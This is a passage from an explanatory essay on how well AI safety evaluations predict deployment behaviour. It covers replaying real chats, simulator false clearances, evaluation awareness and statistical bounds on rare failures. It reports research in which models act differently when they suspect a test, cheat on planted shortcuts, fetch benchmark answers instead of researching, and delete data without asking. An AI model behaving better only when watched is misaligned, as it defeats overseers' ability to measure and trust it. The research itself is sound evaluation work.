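Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Five newer OpenAI models wrote the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. Of the resulting forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They were less accurate than forecasts from recent private data. For the releases in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with private data.

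That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. WildChat conversations even elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools. WildChat is of little use for these because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

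Outsiders usually can't read an AI model's chain of thought. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anyone can also use WildChat to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll had an AI judge look for misbehaviour of any kind in replies from 15 AI models made by four developers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two sets of results ranked those models almost identically. This may not mean that everyday chat reveals a model's tendency to do serious harm, because both rankings may mainly reflect ordinary faults such as poor instruction-following, a possibility Sheahan and Carroll also consider.

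### Did the AI model notice?

Replaying real conversations has another advantage, in that they don't look like tests. The team measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Deployment simulation | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The AI model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
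| The AI model's reasoning discusses how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional evaluations were easy to spot from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations mistaken for evaluations mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

For agents, the advantage has since shrunk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of the company's internal Codex sessions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several AI models produced the original sessions, but differences between models are unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold gap between Astra's rate and the original one.

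### Forecasts for later AI models

OpenAI has kept forecasting but has checked its forecasts less completely afterwards. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it reported a mix of higher and lower rates than for GPT-5.4. It warned that the estimates were probably biased, because simulating GPT-5.4 did not reproduce its real rates. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the card, thezvi observed that there looks to be little overall change if the new simulation is compared with the old one. Nobody has a fair score for these forecasts, because by the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to validly compare them with GPT-5.5's real rates.

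The GPT-5.6 forecasts did better. The simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring recorded increases of similar size. OpenAI also repeated the replicative check on chat by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, and got a median error of 1.5. Some individual errors were too large to be noise.

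The forecast for GPT-6 Astra was an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 actions of that severity or worse for Astra, against 73 for Sol. Counts like these make the direction of the difference fairly secure, although Astra also suspected a test more often. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced that suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

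All these figures depend on graders that read the chain of thought, and Williams and colleagues warn that future AI models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### When a pass in the simulator fails in the room

Deployment simulation forecasts rates over a whole population of conversations. Zhan and colleagues, whose lamps and camera appeared earlier, instead asked how likely a real device is to fail a particular trial that the simulator passes. Their framework, SimVerity, uses two measures.

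- Verdict fidelity is the probability that the simulator and the real deployment give the same verdict.
- False clearance risk is the probability that the real deployment fails, given that the simulator passed.

A simulator can have higher fidelity than another and also a higher false clearance risk. Suppose simulator A passes 90 of 100 trials, of which 9 fail in reality, and correctly fails the other 10. Its results match reality in 91% of trials (its fidelity), and 10% of its passes are wrong (its false clearance risk). Simulator B passes only 10 trials, of which 5 fail in reality, and correctly fails the other 90. Its fidelity is 95%, but its false clearance risk is 50%. Someone who is about to act on a pass should care about the false clearance risk.

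SimVerity can also abstain. Before a session, the camera must pass a check that it can distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. If it fails, for example because of the midday sun, SimVerity counts the trials as missing evidence rather than as agreement.

In the main experiment, the simulator passed all 240 trials of switching a light. The number of trials the real lamps failed depended on how success was defined, which a single figure for "task success" would have hidden. If the command's own completion report had to be right at once, all 240 failed. If the home's software had to report the new state at a chosen moment after the command, 20 failed. If the camera had to show the new state at that moment, 42 failed, all of them when switching off and within a quarter of a second. Once the lamps had settled, none failed.

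Zhan and colleagues then tried to forecast the false clearances. From 586 trials they built a risk profile, a table of failure rates by property, direction (on or off) and type of set-up. They froze the profile and applied it to a set-up in which a door sensor switches a lamp. They had never measured the physical version of this set-up. The passes came from the real home-automation software running with virtual devices, not from the simulator. They scored the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), so lower is better.

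| Forecast | First round (36 trials) | Second round (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One rate per set-up and moment of checking | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Table of each device's past delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting the pass was the worst policy in both rounds. The risk profile beat the simple rate per set-up in all eleven sessions. But the table of past delays, which only records how slow each device has been, beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions in the second round. The researchers closed the curtains and controlled the light for that round, whereas the first took place in natural light. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the table predicts better when conditions are stable and that a structured profile may do better when they change. The eleven sessions also provide less evidence than their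 number suggests, because six of the eight in the second round produced exactly the same sequence of results.

Adding a second simulator barely reduced the risk of false clearance when Zhan and colleagues tried it on 160 of the light trials. The two simulators gave the same result on every trial that both could assess. The second simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not assess the 40 trials with the shortest delay. Requiring a pass from both lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, entirely because the second gave no result on those 40 trials. Both simulators were built on the assumption that a lamp responds instantly, and only testing a real lamp could reveal that error.

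A simulated trial can be compared with a real one only if both contain the same action, and an AI agent may choose a different one. With one local AI model, two agents built by the researchers did what the scenario called for in only 52% to 88% of simulated trials. One of them reached 100% after the researchers switched it to a stronger AI model on a different service. Some of the coding agent's sandbox tasks may therefore have no real counterpart to compare with, even in a perfect copy of a customer's project.

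### How far the forecasts reach

Both studies show statistical predictive validity for stated properties within a stated range. Williams and colleagues can usually forecast the rates of known kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat to within about a factor of two, as long as the AI model has familiar tools and similar users. Zhan and colleagues can forecast how often a light that passed its tests in software will respond late to commands in one particular home. In both cases, while conditions stayed the same, it was hard to improve on forecasts based simply on past records.

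The studies inform different kinds of decisions. An average rate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a release will make ChatGPT worse overall. It is little help to a customer with one database, who would rather know the false clearance risk for the agent's next command. SimVerity provides that kind of figure, but only because its researchers could repeat a harmless action hundreds of times and watch the result, which no company can do with the deletion of live databases.

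Neither result carries over to new tools or new uses. A prefix records what people asked of the old AI model with the tools it had. If the company's earlier coding agent had no access to databases, none of its sessions contains a request to tidy one up, and replaying any number of them would not reveal the mistakes the new agent might make with a live database table. Williams and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not evidence of robustness to a step change in what an AI model can do.

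Zhan and colleagues are just as strict about their own figures, which hold only for the same scenarios, moment of checking, equipment and camera. They repeated the audit in an office and a second home with different equipment, and found no false clearances in 200 trials. The cameras there could not resolve fractions of a second, so the test excluded the brief lags that the first camera had recorded. In the trials that counted, the software waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it, which removed the gap that had caused false reports in the first home. A risk profile learned in the first home would have predicted failures that the new equipment could not produce.

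## What follows if the AI can tell a test from deployment?

In Zeigler's theory, the experimental frame is outside the system, and the system doesn't react to being studied. But an AI model reads everything its testers give it, which may include signs of the frame itself, such as an exam-style question or a task that no real customer would set. If the model infers from these signs that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the frame has become one of the inputs.

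Social scientists have a similar problem because, as Troitzsch noted, asking people about their attitudes may change those attitudes. The theory can describe an AI that distinguishes tests from deployment as a machine with an extra internal state, "this is a test" or "this is real", much as machine B had an internal count of matching inputs. Testing such a machine is harder in practice. If every session in the company's sandbox puts the coding agent into the "test" state, the tests never show how it behaves in the "real" state, and neither would another 10,000 tasks.

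### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for at least three things. An AI model may be able to recognise a test when asked. It may mention unprompted, in its reasoning or its reply, that it might be in a test. Or it may behave differently because it has recognised a test. Only a change in behaviour makes a test result misleading, but most published figures concern recognition and unprompted remarks because those are easier to measure.

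An AI model that identifies a test when asked afterwards may not have recognised it while answering, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six openly available AI models. In all six, a simple statistical probe of the model's internal activity could separate benchmark prompts from real users' messages better than chance. Yet when given 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, each model showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of its answers. Prompts that looked more test-like to the probe were hardly more likely to lead to a remark about being tested (the correlation stayed below 0.19). The probe may partly have picked up differences in style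 between the two sets of prompts, so it is imperfect evidence of recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that six measures of awareness in open AI models were only weakly correlated.

"Believes it is in a test" is shorthand here for processing the situation as a test, so none of this requires an AI model to be conscious.

### How large the gap can be

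Let r_T be the share of test episodes that the AI model takes for tests, and r_D the share of deployment episodes that it takes for tests. Let b_T be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test, and b_D its rate when it believes it is in deployment. Then:

test rate = r_T × b_T + (1 − r_T) × b_D

deployment rate = r_D × b_T + (1 − r_D) × b_D

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting terms gives:

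deployment rate − test rate = (r_T − r_D)(b_D − b_T)

The gap is the product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. An AI model that can't tell tests from deployment has no gap of this kind, and neither does one that can tell but behaves the same in both.

Suppose the coding agent recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests. (Williams and colleagues got figures close to these when they had a second copy of GPT-5.2 classify conversations.) Suppose also that it never deletes data when it believes it is in a test, but does so in 1 in 1,000 tasks when it believes it is in deployment. It will then delete data in 1 in 100,000 test tasks and 95 in 100,000 real ones. The company has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletions in its 10,000 test tasks. Running a million would yield about ten deletions and a fairly precise estimate of the test rate, but the real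 rate would still be 95 times higher.

The table varies the example. In each row, the agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 under one belief and never under the other.

| The agent | r_T | r_D | Test rate per 100,000 | Deployment rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises nearly every test, and misbehaves only when it believes it is in deployment | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 95 |
| Recognises about one test in six, and misbehaves only when it believes it is in deployment | 0.16 | 0.01 | 84 | 99 |
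| Can't tell the two apart, and misbehaves only when it believes it is in deployment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95 | 95 |
| Recognises nearly every test, and misbehaves only when it believes it is in one | 0.99 | 0.05 | 99 | 5 |

The agent in the bottom row is careless because it concludes that nothing around it is real. Tests greatly exaggerate its danger, but it still does some harm in deployment, all of it in real sessions that it mistakes for tests. Developers worry about this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a score for taking seriously harmful actions after concluding that a situation is not real, and Mythos 5.1 did much better on it than Mythos 5.

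The formula assumes that belief is the only difference between the two settings, so that the same b_T and b_D apply in both. This is rarely exactly true. If the sandbox contains no live database, the agent may mishandle live databases in deployment even if it fully believed the sandbox was real, and the formula leaves that error out. The formula also treats belief as either yes or no.

Evaluators have to score test-like and realistic settings separately, because an average across them can't show how much a model's behaviour differs between the two. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Evaluation Differential* with two imaginary AI models. One refuses every harmful request in test-like settings and none in realistic ones, while the other refuses half the requests in both. An evaluator who mixes the settings equally and reports a single figure will give each model a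 refusal rate of 50%, although the gap between settings is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

### How well AI models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) ran the first large study of whether AI models can recognise evaluations. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), nine leading models in that study classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluation or deployment. The best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript.

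Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 AI models. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese AI models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

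These scores have known flaws. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, every AI model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment, so part of what looks like test recognition is a response to writing style. Asking whether a transcript is a test may also suggest that possibility to the AI model. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit, reasoning that an AI model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

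Estimates based on a model's internal activity are much lower. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into words. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of tasks in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real chats from users who had opted in.

The result depends heavily on which measure is used. At 99%, the coding agent's tests miss nearly all of its misbehaviour, but at 16%, the second row of the table, they understate it by only about 15%. The formula needs the share of episodes in which the AI model is treating the situation as a test when it acts, and neither method measures exactly that. Asking the model probably overstates the share, and a translation tool could miss some cases.

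Counts of an AI model's unprompted remarks about being tested are a third source of evidence. They give only a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, but they can still be high. OpenAI reports that when the evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour under these conditions was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

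### What gives a test away

A test can look artificial because of its surroundings or because of the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They built a simulated workplace that closely copied Claude Code's tools, then took ordinary tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulation.

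When Claude models had to say which of two transcripts of ordinary tasks came from an evaluation, most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time, so the surroundings were evidently realistic enough. But the same models could still pick out the tests that the researchers cared about, in which an AI research assistant had a chance to sabotage safety research. Their explanations often cited the unusual sensitivity of the situation or the high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise attributes awareness in open models more to the plausibility of the task than to the realism of the scenario.

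This may matter less than it seems. Souly and colleagues argue that if such a task came up in deployment, it would probably make the AI model suspicious there too, so the test would still be representative. In the formula, r_D has to be the rate for comparable deployment tasks, which could be far above the 5% for ordinary chat. The argument fails if AI models start to get sensitive work routinely, because a task that looks like an obvious test today might then look like ordinary work.

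### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test sometimes clearly changes how an AI model behaves. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an AI model that recognised a web-research benchmark and obtained the answers instead of doing the research. The effect on misconduct is harder to study, because researchers need to know what the same AI model would have done if it had not believed it was being tested.

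One approach is to suppress the belief from inside. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising a test, subtract it while the AI model works, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic has done this for several AI models:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.5.** Suppression made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios that offered a temptation, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). A forum post, *balancing rigor and utility*, gives the change as 0% to 8%.
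- **Claude Opus 4.6.** The system card, quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly going along with misuse and with harmful standing instructions.
- **Claude Mythos Preview.** Cooperation with misuse rose again, but there was little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card.

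All three results suggest that b_D is higher than b_T for at least some behaviour. They are less conclusive about the size of the difference, because subtracting a pattern may disturb more than the belief. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions could make an AI model return nothing. Comparing the result with random interventions of the same strength helps to rule out such side effects as the cause. OpenAI and Apollo got a result in the same direction by changing the AI model's reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that suppressing thoughts about the test increased covert behaviour and that adding them reduced it.

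A simpler approach is to tell the AI model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a planted shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If the line always convinced Fable 5.2, then b_T is about 7% for this task and b_D is at least 34%, since the model may have suspected a test in some of the unlabelled runs too. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

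At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six AI models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, in evaluations and in comparable production work. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it.

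The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because peralice's line also included a purpose (measuring behaviour). If the AI model's behaviour depends on its guess about what the testers want, a single belief of "test" or "not a test" is too coarse, and b_T is an average over many guesses. The sign of the gap would then vary from one evaluation to the next.

### The objection that recognition changes little

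There is a good case that this problem is less serious than it sounds. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which spoken awareness had limited effect on behaviour, and one by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 AI models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests far more often than earlier AI models, but that the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, it found cases in which the AI model treated a situation as a test, never said so, and behaved well. In other cases, the model treated the setting as fake and took the forbidden action anyway.

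So a high rate of recognition does not by itself show that a test has failed. The objection is weaker for rare and serious behaviour. The coding agent in the worked example destroys data 95 times as often in deployment as in testing, but the gap is only 94 in 100,000, or about a tenth of a percentage point. That would fall well below the 1% threshold, so the agent would count among the AI models for which recognition changed nothing.

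The answer can also change between versions, as it seems to have done between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and developers don't always publish the figures needed to judge. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little indication of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, which is what a reader most needs to know.

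### What testers can do about it

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lists three kinds of remedy: make tests more like deployment, limit what AI models learn about evaluations during training, and suppress evaluation awareness directly.

Realism reduces r_T, and real traffic is the most realistic material available. Replaying past conversations brought r_T almost level with r_D for ordinary chat, though less so for OpenAI's later coding agents. But if a company wants to test how its agent responds to a temptation that past traffic doesn't contain, it has to invent one, and the invented task may reveal the test even when everything around it is realistic.

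Whether to limit what AI models learn about evaluations is harder to judge. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) offers some evidence that this knowledge matters. Hua et al. built an AI model to behave differently in tests. They first trained it on documents saying that it adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during evaluations, and then trained it to do so. An AI model could pick up similar expectations from the many published papers on testing, but removing those papers from the training data would also remove much of what it knows about AI safety.

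When Hua and colleagues then tested suppression on this AI model, it wrote code during evaluations as it would in deployment. They had derived the intervention from the original AI model, before the extra training, so it didn't depend on knowing what behaviour to look for. This is encouraging, but they could confirm that suppression worked only because they had decided in advance how the AI model would behave in deployment. With an ordinary AI model nobody knows this, so partial suppression would look much like full suppression. Outside evaluators usually can't try suppression because they have no access to the AI model's internal activity.

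An easier precaution is to measure the AI's awareness of being tested in both settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often an AI model called Beam mentioned being tested in its developers' safety evaluations and in deployment. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which measured resistance to attempts to get around the model's safety training. The developers add that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Similar rates are therefore only weak evidence that the model is equally aware in both settings, though a difference is a useful warning.

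Evaluators should sometimes withhold a conclusion. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenario and two similar ones because the model so often said it was being tested that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What each grade of validity could detect

A check of replicative validity would detect the gap after release, if the behaviour was common enough and was recorded. In the first 100,000 customer tasks, the agent would destroy about 95 databases on average, where the sandbox had predicted one. The company would still not know whether the agent had recognised the sandbox or had never met a live database there. Before release, the company could only check the sandbox against an earlier agent's record, and that agent might not have behaved differently when it suspected a test.

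Predictive validity requires the sandbox to match deployment in its starting state, which includes what the agent believes about its situation. A sandbox that the agent recognises as a test therefore fails this standard, even if every file matches the customer's system. Predictions from it may still come true, but only if the agent's belief doesn't affect its behaviour. The company can't use the sandbox to find out whether it does, because the agent almost never believes it is deployed there.

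Structural validity is the only grade that could, in principle, expose a difference between test and deployment behaviour before release without a convincing imitation of deployment. The explanation "this agent protects data" treats two of the agent's internal states, "this is a test" and "this is real", as one. As with the traffic light, that is valid only if both states lead to the same actions for every input. A suppression experiment is a rough version of this check, in which researchers push the agent from one state towards the other and compare its actions, but only for the inputs they thought to try.

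## What can tests show about behaviour too rare to appear in them?

An AI model can behave the same way in tests and in deployment and still have a fault that no test happens to catch. Suppose the company has solved every problem described so far, so its sandbox tasks are a fair sample of customers' work and the agent never suspects a test. Suppose also that the agent has destroyed nothing in 10,000 of these tasks. How often might it destroy something when working for customers?

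### Three divided by n

If the agent destroys data with probability p on each task, independently of the others, it passes all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 10,000, the company would still get its clean result 37% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against that rate. If p were 3 in 10,000, it would get a clean result only 5% of the time.

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest rate p not ruled out by n clean tests satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

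This means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in the test. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. To work out that chance, the company would also need an estimate of how common dangerous agents were before testing, which the test results don't provide.

A bound of 3 in 10,000 still allows an agent to destroy data about 120 times over the roughly 400,000 coding sessions in Anthropic's half-year of usage data.

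The bound also depends on the tasks being independent. Suppose the company's test-writers made 100 basic tasks and produced 100 variants of each by changing names and file sizes. If the agent treats all the variants of a task alike, the company has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which even small departures from independence greatly changed what an assessor could claim.

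Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A billion conversations with a popular chatbot would produce about 100 cases, but a million tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues give nearly the same example as a limit of deployment simulation. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a developer would need 30 million tests, about 23 times the number of conversations in their whole study.

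These calculations assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches a share s of failures, the chance of a caught failure in each test drops from p to sp, and the bound rises to 3/(sn). A grader that catches half of failures doubles the number of tests needed to 60 million, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 300 million. The company can estimate s by planting failures and counting how many the grader finds, but planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. No number of tests can bound the rate of a kind of failure that the grader never catches.

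Even a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms in 30 million tests, alongside an average of three real failures, and someone would have to read every flagged conversation to tell them apart.

### Software that must almost never fail

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy on a test bench would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

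Fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating the improvement may still take far too long, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as the experimenters removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after its 23rd bug was removed, but finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

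Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer with no prior knowledge has watched a system run without failure for a time t₀, the observer should put its chance of surviving a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). This gives the system only an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, after 10,000 clean tasks the coding agent has about a 2.4% chance of getting through the next 400,000 without destroying anything.

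A good record with earlier products justifies only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for someone with no prior knowledge. After five harmless releases, a developer can therefore claim a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the sixth will be harmless too. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

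AI developers have some advantages over the aircraft engineers of 1993. They can run thousands of copies of an AI model in parallel, and a target of one failure in 10 million conversations is far looser than the flight system's, which works out at about 3 in 10^15 inputs. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can certify a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated surroundings are right and whether the program that judges the outputs can be trusted. In an AI test, these are the sandbox and the grader, which are among the weaker parts of the test.

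### What prior evidence can add

The 3/n bound uses only the test results, but the company may have other relevant knowledge. For example, it may have carefully checked a separate program that blocks dangerous commands from the agent. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed, so they have to invent some of the prior, and when the tests contain no failures, the invented details can strongly affect the answer.

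Conservative Bayesian inference avoids inventing them. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than ε". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the assessor uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. When no failures have occurred, the worst case puts all the assessor's confidence, θ, exactly at ε, and all the doubt just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

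θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers needs only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

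The same formula applies to the coding agent. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the agent destroys data in at most 1 task in 10,000, and has prior evidence about a rate of 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean tasks needed | Confidence after 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 7,500 | 96% |
| 50% | About 30,000 | 73% |
| 10% | About 52,000 | 23% |

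The middle row requires about as many tasks as the 3/n rule. In the top row, most of the final confidence comes from the 90% confidence held before testing, so the company has to defend that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The agent's command-blocker might qualify, but the trained AI model almost certainly wouldn't, because nobody can yet verify such a model that way.

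However many tests are run without a failure, this method can't support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the worst case always leaves the rate at ε. For example, an assessor whose prior evidence only supports a bound of 1 in a million can't use it to claim 1 in 10 million.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven safely in City A and then moves to City B, which closely resembles the step from sandbox to deployment. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed in City A. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no less safe in City B, it needs no further miles there. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if 80% confident, 170 million. The last figure is larger than the 69 million needed in City A because the strong prior evidence applied only to City A.

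Driving more miles in City A reduces the number needed in City B only up to a point, after which the number rises again. A very good record in City A is also what we would expect if that city were simply safer for this car, and a cautious assessor has to give that suspicion more weight as the incident-free miles accumulate. The same problem faces a company that responds to doubts about its sandbox by running another billion tasks in it.

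Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from incomplete failure logs, even when they try to use them conservatively. The logs they studied record that a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. AI deployment logs that record only "task failed" could lead assessors to the same mistake.

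### Making failures common and correcting for it

A tester can also make the failures more frequent on purpose and then undo the distortion in the arithmetic. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in real use, q(x) its probability in the test, and h(x) be 1 if the AI model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. After k test cases, the estimated real failure rate is

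(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Each failure counts for less than one if the test made that case more common than it really is.

Suppose 1 customer session in 1,000 involves a live database, and the agent wipes the database in 1 of every 1,000 such sessions. The overall rate is one in a million. In a random sample of 10,000 sessions, the company would expect ten with a live database and 0.01 failures, so it would almost certainly see nothing. Instead it draws half of its 10,000 sessions from those with live databases, and sees five failures. The weight of each is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 5 × 0.002/10,000, which is one in a million, as it should be. (Dividing the cases into groups and sampling each at its own rate, as here, is called stratified sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest it as an extension of their method.)

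The company now knows a good deal about live databases, but it has only 5,000 failure-free sessions of all other kinds combined. The 3/n bound for those is 6 in 10,000, about 600 times the rate it has just estimated. Importance sampling measures failures where the tester already suspects them and does little to exclude failures elsewhere. The formula works only if the test gives some probability to every case that can fail in real use. If the test never produces a certain kind of failure, that kind adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate is too low and the results would not show the error.

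*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an AI model's replies. It estimates how often a model, which chooses its words partly at random, will give a harmful answer to a fixed request. To make harmful answers more common, the researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it is less likely to refuse, sample replies from this unsafe version, and weight each reply by how probable it was under the original. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

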